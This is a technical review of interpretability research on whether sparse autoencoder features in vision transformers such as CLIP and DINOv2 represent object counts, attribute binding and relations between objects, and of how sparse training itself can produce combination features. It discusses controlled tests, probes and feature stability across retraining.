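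The researchers found the feature by comparing prompts that differed in number. It belongs to the part of the network that processes the image. Its activation was about the same for three and five apples, and about five times as high for five apples as for one. They conclude that it encodes multiplicity rather than an exact count. The similar activation for three and five is evidence against a feature that simply grows with number. But the researchers didn't control the size of the generated apples. If the apples in groups of five were smaller than those in groups of three, the two groups could cover a similar area, and a feature that responds to that area would show the same pattern.

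In a separate experiment, they amplified the features for numerals in the part of the network that processes text. All 16 prompts asked for five objects, and each produced five images per condition:

| Amplified numeral | Average number of objects |
|---|---|
| None | 5.31 |
| Three | 4.33 |
| Four | 5.49 |
| Five | 6.44 |
| Seven | 8.05 |

Larger numerals produced more objects, but the average never matched the numeral. Amplifying "five" moved the average further from five. This may be because "five red apples" activated a mixture of text features for numbers from two to eight and for "several", while the feature for "three" dominated for "three red apples".

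One annotator counted the objects without knowing the condition. When a vision-language model repeated the counts, the averages changed by at most 0.4. The difference between amplifying "four" and amplifying nothing is smaller than that, so it deserves little weight, while the difference between "three" and "seven" is far larger. The experiment shows that the text features influence quantity, but the effect of the multiplicity feature remains untested because the researchers amplified only the numerals.

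### Why a successful probe isn't a counting feature

A probe may be able to read the number of objects in an image even if no SAE feature represents it, because the probe can use an entire activation vector, or an average of many vectors, while an SAE feature has a single direction and a threshold.

Averaging over patches can produce a count even if no token contains one. Suppose each of $N$ apples lies in its own patch, and an "apple here" feature has an activation of 1 on those patches and 0 elsewhere. In an image with 196 patches, the average activation is $N/196$, which a linear probe can multiply by 196 to get the exact number. Nothing in these tokens would lead an SAE trained on them to learn any feature other than "apple here".

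Aota and colleagues used this principle deliberately in another method, which estimates the number in each small region and adds the results. It reduced the error of a convolutional network, ResNet-50, from 0.78 to 0.51 for hexagons. Successful probes of the [CLS] token are better evidence that the network itself has combined information from different patches. *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Hasani, Izadi and colleagues, 2026) also provides such evidence, reporting that individual visual tokens carry count information that can be transferred to other contexts. The most informative image region was not always the last object. Hasani and colleagues attribute this to the vision encoder combining information across the whole image.

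Even within one token, several features may together encode the number of objects. Suppose a dictionary contains features for "at least two", "at least three" and "at least four", each with an activation of 0 or 1. For one to four objects, the number is 1 plus the sum of the three activations. A probe can also detect exactly three objects with perfect accuracy by subtracting "at least four" from "at least three", even though the dictionary has no feature for exactly three.

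Another possibility is that number shares its directions with other quantities. In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed black and white dots to 12 kinds of network, including a ViT, and compared how the networks represented the number of dots and the proportion that were white. In AlexNet, an older convolutional network, a linear classifier identified the larger of two groups with 84.5 per cent accuracy before training and 85.4 per cent after. Training made more difference when the classifier had to identify the group with the higher proportion of white dots and that group had fewer white dots, with accuracy rising from 49.9 to 60.6 per cent.

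Cho and colleagues then altered the activations of trained networks to change the angle between the directions for number and proportion. This barely affected how accurately a probe could read either quantity. But when the angle was smaller, removing the directions for one quantity hurt the readout of the other more. A probe can therefore be accurate even if number has no direction of its own. An SAE feature along a shared direction would respond to both quantities, so its activation alone wouldn't show which had changed.

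Researchers have also looked for counting in attention heads. Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, split CLIP's image representation into the contributions of individual heads in the late layers. For each head, they found the text descriptions that explained most of the variation in its output. For some heads, these descriptions shared a theme, such as "counting" or "location".

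This suggests that number influences CLIP's output, but a head contains many directions, and a label based on text doesn't separate number from area. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) notes that CLIP has few heads relative to the concepts it could learn, so each head encodes several. A "counting" head also doesn't mean that the model counts well. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) describes counting as a well-documented weakness of models like CLIP, and fine-tunes them using captions with deliberately wrong numbers to improve their counting.

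No published study appears to have run a controlled test of whether individual SAE features of a ViT image encoder represent number. The procedure in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), which looks for features that represent objects and a relation, would be a good starting point. It ranks features by AUROC, the probability that a random image with a property activates the feature more than a random image without the property, and then checks the top-ranked features on new images.

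The check on new images is essential when the dictionary is large. With 50 images of at least three objects, 50 images of fewer, and 50,000 features that respond at random, the best feature would have an AUROC of about 0.75 by luck. New images of the same kind would rule out features that scored well by luck, but not features that respond to total object area. If the first images kept object size fixed, the new ones should keep total area fixed. A feature that responds to area would then drop to about 0.5, while one that responds to three or more objects should keep its high score.

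## Object combinations and relations tested with controlled images

If the images that activate a feature most strongly all show a dog on a leash, the feature might respond only when both objects are present, add up its responses to each, or respond fully to either one. Testing it on images with both objects, only the dog, only the leash, and neither is enough to distinguish these possibilities.

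### Neither object, each alone, and both

The images show the same room empty, with object A (the dog), with object B (the leash), and with both. If $f$ is the feature's activation, the interaction is

$$I = f(A\text{ and }B) - f(A) - f(B) + f(\text{neither})$$

In other words, the interaction is how much more the dog adds to the activation when there is a leash than when there isn't. Here are three invented features:

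| Invented feature | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Additive | 0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Either object suffices | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 | −1.7 |

Adding the dog raises the conjunction feature's activation by 2.2 when the leash is present, but by only 0.1 in the empty room. It raises the additive feature's activation by 1.1 in both cases. If a feature responds to either object, adding the dog has little effect once the leash has activated it.

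Researchers would need many sets of four images with different rooms, breeds and positions. The interaction is also noisier than the activations it comes from. If the average activation for each kind of image has an independent error of 0.1, the interaction has an error of 0.2.

A positive interaction doesn't prove that the feature is specific to dogs and leashes. A feature for "more than one object" would have activations of 0, 0, 0 and 1, so its interaction would be 1 for any two objects. Replacing the leash with a cup would distinguish the two cases. A positive interaction also doesn't show whether the conjunction comes from the ViT or from the SAE's encoder.

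### Which attribute belongs to which object

The four-image test doesn't test binding, which means linking each attribute to the right object. Suppose a feature fires whenever an image contains something red and a square, even if they are different objects. It fires for a red square but not for a red circle alone or a blue square alone, so it passes the test for a conjunction. However, it also fires for a blue square next to a red circle, even though that image contains no red square.

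A swap test compares an image of a red square and a blue circle with an image of a blue square and a red circle. Both images contain the same colours and shapes and, if the two shapes have equal areas, the same amount of each colour. A feature for red squares should fire only for the first image. The objects' positions should also be swapped in half of the images of each type, since otherwise a feature for "red on the left" could pass the test.

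This confound occurs in existing test sets such as PUG:SPAR, a set of computer-generated animal scenes in which attributes such as "blue" and "grass" go with objects on the left, and "red" and "stone" with objects on the right. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) therefore introduces PUG:SPARE, a version that assigns attributes independently of position. For a relation such as eating, the swap exchanges predator and prey instead of colours.

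### CLIP's captions and CLIP's image vectors

Researchers have often described CLIP as a bag-of-words model, meaning that it treats an image or a caption as an unordered set of concepts. The usual evidence comes from tests that swap attributes in the caption. For an image of an orange square and a blue triangle, CLIP often scores "a blue square and an orange triangle" as highly as the correct caption.

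Koishigarina and colleagues confirmed this failure, but then tested the image vectors without any captions. For each kind of object, they trained a linear probe to read the object's attribute from CLIP's vector for a two-object scene. They also trained a single matrix that transforms CLIP's text vectors before the comparison with the image vectors, leaving both encoders unchanged. These are the accuracies on three synthetic datasets, including CLEVR, which shows simple coloured solids:

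| Dataset | Choosing the right caption | Attribute probe on the image vector | Choosing the right caption after the text transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Random guessing gives 0.50 for captions and 0.12 or 0.25 for the probe. The probe's baseline is too low, because a probe that detected which two colours were present, but not which object had which, would still be right about half the time. A better comparison is an encoder that Koishigarina and colleagues trained to recognise attributes without linking them to objects. Probes on its image vectors reached 0.66, well below 0.96.

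The two results therefore differ because the tasks differ. CLIP's image vectors record which attribute belongs to which object in these scenes, but matching images to captions makes little use of this information. An SAE trained on CLIP's image activations could therefore contain a genuine "red square" feature, even if labels based on CLIP's text scores fail to identify it.

Binding is harder to decode in crowded scenes. On CLEVR, image probe accuracy fell from about 0.9 with two objects to around 0.6 with many. In a separate search task, a linear classifier had to detect a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. Its accuracy stayed above 0.80 with up to 35 objects, even though the target added no new colour or shape.

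### Scene vectors as sums of objects

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, explain why these probes work. They found that the vector of a two-object scene is roughly the sum of one vector for each object:

$$f(\text{scene}) \approx u_{\text{red square}} + u_{\text{blue circle}}$$

With separate estimates for each position, such sums explained 77 to 84 per cent of the variance in CLIP's image vectors and 79 to 88 per cent in DINOv2's, depending on the dataset. On PUG:SPARE, they explained 53 per cent for a network with random weights. Subtracting one object's vector and adding another's also produced vectors that probes classified as the edited scene.

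The object vectors in turn resemble sums of their attributes, but they can't be exact sums. If the vector for "red square" were exactly red plus square, both images in the swap test would have the same vector, red plus square plus blue plus circle, and no probe could separate them. Binding must therefore depend on a part of the vector that is specific to each combination. According to Uselis and colleagues, CLIP builds this part differently for different combinations, so a simple network can't predict it for combinations it wasn't trained on. They also trained small transformers from scratch on synthetic scenes. With enough different combinations in the training data, these models learned to combine attributes by something like multiplication, and this did generalise to new combinations.

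This structure affects how to interpret the four-image test. Uselis and colleagues note that the representation of a two-object scene lies roughly between those of the corresponding single-object scenes, so adding a second object may weaken the first one's contribution. Suppose a feature responds with 1.1 to the dog, 1.2 to the leash and 0 to the empty room, and the representation of the combined scene lies exactly halfway between those of the dog and leash scenes. A linear readout gives 1.15 for the combined scene, and the interaction is −1.15. Averaging can therefore produce a negative interaction even if the feature doesn't represent the dog and the leash as interchangeable. If an unrelated cup lowers the response to the dog just as much, averaging is the more likely explanation.

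### Selective neurons and superposition

Another proposed explanation for CLIP's failures is that its neurons mix concepts. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) drew 500 images, each with one to five objects, using five shapes, six colours and five positions. They recorded 24,576 neurons in the MLP output layers of CLIP ViT-L/14. Because these are individual neurons rather than SAE features, the results describe the mixtures that an SAE is supposed to separate.

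For each neuron, they took the 30 images with the highest activations and counted how often each of the 16 attributes (shapes, colours and positions) appeared. They calculated the entropy of these shares, as for label entropy, and treated neurons with low values as selective. This search favours combinations. If every top image contains one object, a neuron that responds to red regardless of shape and position has an entropy of about 3.1 bits, while a neuron whose top images contain only red squares has about 2.4. But low entropy doesn't distinguish a neuron that detects a true conjunction from an additive one.

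One selective neuron, in layer 16, responded strongly to images of a single object if the object was a circle, a square or pink. It therefore looks more like a disjunction of these properties than a conjunction, though the four-image test would be needed to measure how they combine.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues conclude that this superposition hinders CLIP's ability to bind attributes to objects. To test the connection, they scored every pair of properties for superposition, based on the 1,000 most selective neurons. Pairs with higher scores tended to lie closer together in CLIP's output, and CLIP's vectors for them were easier to confuse. They describe the correlation as weak and say it needs further investigation.

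The score can be the same whether or not individual neurons mix the two properties. It adds each neuron's share for one property to its share for the other, then sums over neurons. If one neuron has a share of 0.4 for red and none for square, and another has the reverse, the score is 0.8, and neither neuron mixes the properties. If both neurons have a share of 0.2 for each property, they do mix them, but the score is still 0.8. The correlation therefore can't establish that shared neurons cause the confusion.

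The same study made heatmaps of the image regions that affect CLIP's match with a caption. For "a green square", the heatmap highlighted both a red square and a green circle. This illustrates the caption problem, but Koishigarina and colleagues' probes show that the image vector can still contain the correct binding despite such a failure.

### Where the network keeps binding information

A scene can be described by a feature code, which lists the properties present, or by an object code, which lists the objects. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, use this distinction to measure binding in bits. If $O$ is the object code and $Z$ is the network's representation, the binding information is

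$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z)$$

Here $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the objects before looking at $Z$, and $H(O \mid Z)$ is what remains afterwards. In the swap test, both images have the feature code "red, blue, square, circle", so knowing the properties doesn't tell them apart. If the two images are equally likely, $H(O)$ is 1 bit. A representation that always separates them has 1 bit of binding information, and a true bag of words has none.

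Huang and colleagues estimated this quantity by training probes on several pretrained ViTs. The [CLS] token held less than half of the binding information in multi-object scenes, while the full set of patch tokens held nearly all of it. The linear probes that achieved 0.95 to 0.99 on CLIP's image vectors had a different task, which may explain the apparent conflict with this result. They had to name one attribute of a known object in a two-object scene, whereas recovering the object code means determining which of all possible objects are present. Accuracy dropped in crowded CLEVR scenes, which suggests that this difference matters.

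The choice of token therefore matters for SAEs too. An SAE trained on [CLS], like Fry's, may not receive some of the information that a binding feature would need. Patch tokens do contain this information, but it may be spread across many of them, and an SAE trained on patches encodes one token at a time.

One way to study this spread-out information is to test whether two patches belong to the same object. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to decide this from pairs of patch vectors $x$ and $y$, using photographs in which people had outlined the objects. Their best probe is quadratic, meaning that it multiplies entries of one vector by entries of the other:

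$$p(\text{same object}) = \sigma(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b)$$

The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ project the patches into a smaller space, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. Always answering "different" would be correct 72.6 per cent of the time. The table gives the best accuracy for four large models and the depth of the best layer, where 0 is the start of the network and 1 the end:

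| Model | Accuracy (per cent) | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.2 | 0.78 |
| Supervised ViT | 84.2 | 0.39 |
| CLIP | 82.9 | 0.65 |
| MAE | 76.3 | 0.13 |

MAE barely beats the baseline, so the signal depends on training and not just on the architecture. DINOv2's result shows that the signal doesn't require captions. Li and colleagues also took the part of DINOv2's activations that their probe used and shuffled it across the patches of each image. This lowered a score for outlining individual objects from 35.1 to 28.2 per cent, so that part helps separate objects.

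A probe can be accurate on random pairs yet weak on distant ones, because patches of the same object are usually close together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured the effect of distance while holding object size roughly constant. For DINOv3 on everyday photographs, the probe's average probability of "same object" fell from 0.69 for neighbouring patches to 0.44 for patches more than 15 apart. The decline was roughly exponential and levelled off above zero. CLIP showed a similar decline, while MAE's signal was again close to chance.

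The probe was also 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes. Matching the pairs for distance or size left the gap almost unchanged, while the gap was only about half as large with a simple measure of patch similarity. Same-class pairs are the hardest case for a feature such as "repeated identical animals", because the network is more likely to represent two sheep as parts of one object than it is to represent a sheep and a dog that way.

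This problem gets worse in deeper layers. In a test image with several red cars, Li and colleagues found that DINOv2's middle layers distinguished individual cars, while later layers increasingly grouped the cars together. Researchers usually look for high-level features in late layers, but those layers may be a poor place to look for relations between individuals of one kind. Singal found the class effect strongest in the middle layers of DINOv2 and the early layers of DINOv3, so the pattern differs between models and perhaps between measurements.

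"Same object" is a relation between two tokens, so an SAE feature could at most mark the patches of one particular object. Another component would have to compare the marks.

### Judging same and different

In an earlier study, *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024), Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues found a relation that corresponds to a direction in the activations. They fine-tuned several pretrained ViTs on two tasks with simple objects in 16 shapes and 16 colours. In the discrimination task, the model had to classify two objects by whether they matched in both shape and colour. In the relational match-to-sample task, the image contained two pairs of objects. The correct answer was "same" if the objects matched within both pairs or within neither, so the model had to compare one relation with another. CLIP and DINOv2 reached at least 97 per cent accuracy on both tasks.

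Lepori and colleagues found that these models process images in two stages. In CLIP's first six layers, which they call the perceptual stage, tokens mainly attended to other tokens of the same object. In the next stage, the relational stage, attention shifted to the other object in the pair, peaking at layer 6 in the discrimination task and layer 5 in the matching task. Attention between the two pairs in the matching task peaked later.

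The researchers looked for the part of an object's activation that represents its colour and replaced it with the corresponding part from another image, to learn what the perceptual stage produces. If two objects had the same shape but different colours, a successful replacement would make the model answer "same". The method also worked for shape without disturbing colour. These replacements succeeded in the early layers but were no better than chance from layer 5 onwards.

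They then tested how abstract the comparison was by inserting vectors for artificial colours and shapes. The model still compared objects correctly when these vectors were sums of familiar ones, so it hadn't just memorised the training objects. It was less reliable with blends of familiar vectors and failed with random ones.

The clearest evidence for an abstract relation comes from the matching task. A linear probe on the tokens of one pair classified the pair as matching or non-matching with near-perfect accuracy from about layer 5. Adding the probe's "different" direction to a matching pair at layer 5 reliably made CLIP treat the pair as non-matching, whereas adding the "same" direction had little effect. The direction worked across different shapes and colours, as a feature for the relation "same as" should. In deeper layers, the probe remained accurate but the intervention stopped working,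 so a relation can still be decoded from tokens that no longer determine the answer in the same way.

A ViT trained from scratch did not develop this ability, scoring 50.1 per cent on the matching task, which is chance. Adding two training objectives, one to separate colour from shape and the other to encourage the attention stages, raised the score to 94.1 per cent, but the model scored only 77.4 per cent on new combinations of shape and colour.

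The study shows that ViTs can learn an abstract "same as" relation, but it doesn't show that CLIP had such a feature before fine-tuning. Every object also fitted neatly into one patch or a block of four, unlike real animals. The later work on patch pairs avoids both limitations by using unmodified networks and natural photographs, but it tests whether patches belong to one object rather than whether two objects match. It therefore supports the perceptual stage more than the relational one.

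### A relation that the SAE didn't isolate

*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* gives the most direct test of SAE features for a relation, in this case whether a construction worker is near an excavator. It uses 355 pairs of images, with the same worker pasted near the machine in one image and far from it in the other. Both objects appear in both images, so a feature that detects only that both are present can't distinguish the two. A third version of each scene has no worker.

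In Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, single SAE features tracked the objects well. On new images, the best worker feature had an AUROC of 0.857 and the best excavator feature 0.826, where 0.5 is chance. The best feature for near versus far, from a language-model layer, reached only 0.548. A linear probe on the whole activation at that layer reached about 0.82, so the information was available but no single feature captured it. In the vision encoder, the probe reached at most about 0.70.

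The paper concludes that the relation is distributed over many features. That is plausible, but the SAE's training may also not have favoured learning it. Most of the 50,000 training images were everyday photographs, and the SAE left 16 to 20 per cent of the variance unexplained. The probes also used activations averaged over all tokens, which obscures the location information needed to identify "near".

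The distance probe's score fell to 0.521 on unedited construction photographs, while the object probes still worked. The distance probe may have learned something specific to a single, cleanly pasted worker moving along a level strip of ground, rather than distance in general.

Even the relation the model did represent had little influence on its answers. When asked whether the excavator risked striking the worker, Qwen answered "hazard" for 11 per cent of scenes without a worker, 76 per cent with a distant worker and 85 per cent with a nearby one. Adding a worker anywhere changed its score 2.4 times as much as moving the worker into danger. A feature that drives the "hazard" answer could therefore be mistaken for one that detects the dangerous relation when it mainly detects that both objects are present.

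## How sparse training can itself produce combination features

A feature that passes the four-image test for a dog and a leash may still come more from the SAE's training than from the ViT. Suppose the ViT represents the two objects separately, as perpendicular directions of length 1, $a$ for the dog and $b$ for the leash, and adds them when both are present. Sparse training can still produce a separate feature for "dog on a leash".

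### One active feature costs less than two

A photograph with both objects has the activation $a+b$. An SAE with separate dog and leash features rebuilds it by setting both to 1. A single feature with the decoder direction $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ rebuilds it equally well with an activation of 1.41:

$$a+b = 1\cdot a + 1\cdot b \quad (\text{L1 cost } 2), \qquad a+b=\sqrt2\cdot\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}\quad(\text{L1 cost } \sqrt2\approx 1.41)$$

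The combined feature therefore lowers the penalty by $0.59\lambda$ without reducing accuracy. This argument requires decoder directions of length 1, which SAE training usually enforces because the SAE could otherwise avoid the penalty by lengthening the decoder directions and shrinking the activations. With $n$ perpendicular concepts, the penalty falls from $n\lambda$ to $\sqrt n\,\lambda$, so the reduction grows as more concepts are combined.

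A TopK SAE doesn't penalize the size of activations, but the combined feature takes up one of its $k$ slots instead of two. The freed slot helps only if the image contains something else to describe, so the pressure to combine features is strongest when $k$ is small and images are crowded.

Under either rule, a combination feature helps the SAE only on images that contain the whole combination. If a pair appears in a share $p$ of images, giving it its own feature lowers the average penalty by $0.59p\lambda$. The reduction is 100 times larger for a pair found in one image in 100 than for a pair found in one in 10,000, so training favors features for frequent combinations. Sparse training is therefore a more natural explanation for a "bird on a branch" feature than for a feature for one animal eating another, though a large dictionary may have room even for features that help only slightly.

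### A threshold that only the pair can pass

The combined feature also has to stay off when only one object is present. The function from the earlier conjunction example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(A+B-1.5)$, ensures this when $A$ and $B$, the strengths of the dog and the leash, are each 0 or 1. Multiplying the weights and the bias by 2.83 raises the output for the pair from 0.5 to 1.41, the activation that the decoder needs.

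The threshold detects the combination only if neither object can pass it alone. A very prominent dog with a strength of 2 would activate the feature without a leash, so a fair test should include images of very prominent dogs without leashes.

A threshold can make a feature respond to a combination of concepts even when combining them doesn't reduce the sparsity penalty. SAEs can learn negative biases, which act as thresholds, to suppress weak interference between overlapping directions. Suppose a dog feature needs a score above 0.9, a small, distant dog contributes 0.8, and the leash direction overlaps enough to add 0.2. The feature would then activate for such a dog only when it is on a leash.

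A TopK SAE can select combinations through competition instead. With $k=1$ and encoder directions equal to the decoder directions, the dog, leash and combined features score 1, 1 and 1.41 for the pair, so the SAE selects the combined feature. For the dog alone, they score 1, 0 and 0.71, so it selects the dog feature. Competition can also keep a feature inactive when its concept is present, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) call rank interference in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. A dog feature that is inactive in crowded scenes for this reason might look like a feature for solitary dogs.

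A feature's decoder direction gives some evidence of where a combination comes from. The direction $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ lies in the plane of $a$ and $b$. If the ViT has a component specific to the combination, as Uselis and colleagues found in CLIP, part of the feature's direction should lie outside that plane.

### Splitting, absorption and the size of the dictionary

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the role of dictionary size with three colours and three shapes. Six features, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. Nine features allow one for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one has to be active. With eight features, an SAE could keep the original six and add one for each of the two most frequent combinations. Ten colours, ten shapes and five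 positions already make 500 combinations, so even a large dictionary can cover only some of the combinations in natural photographs.

In feature splitting, several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace a broad feature from a smaller one. A "dog" feature might split into breeds, or it might split into "dog on grass", "dog indoors" and "dog on a leash". The last three look like combinations, although the ViT may represent dogs and their surroundings the same way as before.

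Absorption happens when a specific feature takes over cases that a general feature should also cover. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, cite an example from language models, where a feature for words starting with L may stay off for "lion" because "lion" has its own feature. In the dog example, the combined feature already rebuilds the whole activation when there is a leash, so the dog feature should stay off. An encoder that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(A-B)$ does this, giving 1 for a dog alone and 0 for a dog on a leash.

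Absorption can produce misleading results in the tests described earlier. This dog feature has an interaction of −1 in the four-image test and appears to encode "dog without a leash". If a "several dogs" feature absorbed the group photographs in the same way, the ordinary dog feature would fire only for single dogs and could be mistaken for a feature that encodes "exactly one".

A larger dictionary can also capture information that a smaller one misses. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes on two language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, by moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768. Adding such features tended to improve the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so they contributed information it lacked. Many others overlapped with existing features, and some resembled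 several at once, as combinations would. The same test could work on a predation feature that appears only in a large vision dictionary. If adding it to a smaller SAE improved the reconstruction of predation scenes, the feature would carry information beyond what "snake" and "frog" already provide.

Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE broke each direction into about four parts from a dictionary of 2,304. The parts of a feature for Albert Einstein were scientists, famous people, astronomy, things German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When a language model was given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

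The meta-SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. The other 45 per cent may include components specific to each feature, or the meta-SAE may have been too small. A direction that splits into parts doesn't necessarily result from the SAE's training. GPT-2 could represent Einstein as one thing whose direction overlaps with its directions for other scientists, much as a ViT's direction for dogs probably overlaps with its directions for other animals.

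### Training the same SAE again

If a combination feature reflects the ViT, it should ideally reappear when the SAE is retrained from a different random start. Paulo and Belrose tested this on language models. They matched the features of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the two encoder directions and between the two decoder directions. Two SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent of their features. Two with about 33,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent, and even across nine runs, about 35 per cent of the features in one run appeared in none of the other eight.

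Overlap fell as the dictionary grew and rose with longer training. The features that fired least often were the least likely to recur, so features for rare relations such as eating may be hard to reproduce. Many unshared features were still easy to interpret, so a readable grid of images is little evidence that a feature would reappear after retraining.

In vision, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained dictionaries of 2,000 features on DINOv2 four times, changing only the random seed. They measured stability as the average cosine similarity between the decoder directions of two runs after the best one-to-one matching:

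| Method | Variance explained (per cent) | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 83.9 | 0.710 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5 | 0.542 |
| Convex matrix factorisation | 55.5 | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3 | 0.927 |

As a first approximation, Fel and colleagues read a stability of about 0.5 as meaning that half the features recur and the other half are new. The same score could also mean that most features recur imprecisely. The L1 penalty gave more stable features than TopK in both language and vision.

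Archetypal SAEs, such as the one that revealed the "Elsewhere" concepts, build their decoder directions as weighted averages of real activations. The relaxed version lets the directions differ slightly from these averages. In practice, the averages are taken over 32,000 cluster centres, and in the published pseudocode each dictionary entry starts at one of them. If the runs share their centres, some of the agreement between them may come from the shared starting point.

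Stability also doesn't ensure that a dictionary separates combinations from their parts. Leashes mostly appear with dogs, so an average over activations with a leash will usually reflect dogs too. A stable dictionary could therefore learn the same mixture in every training run. Fel and colleagues tested whether SAEs recover single objects, using collages of four objects drawn from sets of 9 to 20. On DINOv2, the best feature for each object detected its presence with an average accuracy of 0.81 for the TopK SAE and 0.94 for the relaxed archetypal SAE. Always answering "absent" would score 0.56 with nine objects and 0.80 with 20, so the TopK result is weak. But each dictionary had exactly as many entries as there were objects, so it couldn't have separate features for combinations as well as for every object.

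One of the relaxed archetypal SAE's features in DINOv2 fires on barbers but not on their clients. It is a promising candidate for representing a relation, because it distinguishes two people with different roles in the same scene. But it might instead respond to any standing person with raised arms, which an image of someone in that pose with no client would help test.

Different runs may divide the same space into different SAE features. Kurochkin (2026) reports in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that individually unstable features concentrate in subspaces that recur across runs. The unstable features contributed little to reconstruction and mostly responded to rare surface forms, which suggests that the results come from text. In the dog example, one run might learn $a$ and $b$, and another $a$ and $(a+b)/\sqrt2$. Both pairs span the same plane, but only the second run has a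 "dog on a leash" feature. Finding the plane in every run would be good evidence that the ViT represents dogs and leashes, but no evidence that it represents the combination as a unit.

### Features from networks with random weights

A random-model control changes the network the SAE is trained on, instead of retraining the SAE on the same network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. For each of 100 features per SAE, a language model wrote an explanation, then used it to judge which marked words really activated the feature.

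In many settings, the scores for trained and random networks were similar, especially in the larger models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores dropped to near chance. Using the same vector for a word each time is evidently enough to produce features that can be explained well, even if the network has learned nothing.

Trained and random networks still produced different kinds of features. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spread over different words. In trained networks the spread increased with depth, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In random networks the features stayed tied to one or a few words at every depth.

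These results suggest a control for image models, though they don't transfer directly to images. Researchers could train an SAE on a ViT with random weights, using the same photographs, and look for combination features there. A feature for red beside green might well appear, since the colours are already in the pixels. A feature for mothers with their young shouldn't appear, and if something like it did, repeated textures or sizes would be a likely explanation. The noise experiment in *From Noise to Narrative* used a trained ViT and random input instead, so it can't rule out features that would appear even in an untrained ViT.

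### Concept hierarchies and features with two parents

When a combination feature such as "dog on a leash" is active, the features for "dog" and "leash" should be active too. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) looked for such relations in SAEs trained on CLIP, DINOv2 and the image encoder of Gemma 4. They built a graph from 500,000 images, linking a general "parent" feature to a specific "child" feature if the parent was usually active when the child was, and evaluated it on another 500,000 images.

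For a TopK SAE on CLIP, the graph contained about 2,120 features and 3,011 links. Because there are more links than features, some children must have at least two parents. Those children are good candidates for combinations, although a child could also have two parents that are both broader categories, as "terrier" might have "dog" and "furry animal". The graph would also miss a combination that had fully absorbed its parts, because the parents would then be inactive when the child was active.

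Even among linked features, Grandien and colleagues found what they call soft absorption, in which the parent feature activates more weakly when the child activates more strongly. The dog feature might stay active but weaken as the leash becomes more prominent. A researcher who plotted the dog feature's activation against the leash's visibility could conclude that leashes inhibit the ViT's representation of dogs, when the SAE has only moved part of that representation into another feature.

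Most of the hierarchies had only two levels. The TopK SAE had about 80 features at the third level or deeper, while a Matryoshka variant, which has to reconstruct activations with several different numbers of active features, had 1,147. The main trends were similar for all three image encoders, so Grandien and colleagues attribute the difficulties to SAE training more than to the encoders. One example that does reflect the encoder is a CLIP feature for "pool", which had children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, presumably because captions use the same word for them.

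### Which combinations an encoder can create

The threshold $A+B>1.5$ is a straight line that separates the point for "both" from the other three. Zhang and colleagues generalise this. A ReLU feature fires on one side of a flat boundary, so one feature can separate a concept exactly only if the smallest convex region around its examples doesn't touch the corresponding region around everything else. Their theorems cover whether suitable features can exist, but not whether training finds them.

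Suppose the ViT represents number along a straight line, so that equal steps in number are equal steps in the activation. A feature's score for three objects is then the average of its scores for two and four, so it can't be positive for three unless it is also positive for two or four. This means no single ReLU feature can encode "exactly three". Two features can encode it together if one is active for more than two objects and the other for fewer than four, because both are active only for three.

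"Same as" has this problem too. If the activation only records separately whether each of two objects is red or blue, the two matching cases lie at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the other two corners. No encoder of any kind could detect eating if the ViT only added "snake" and "frog", just as no probe could separate plain sums of colours and shapes.

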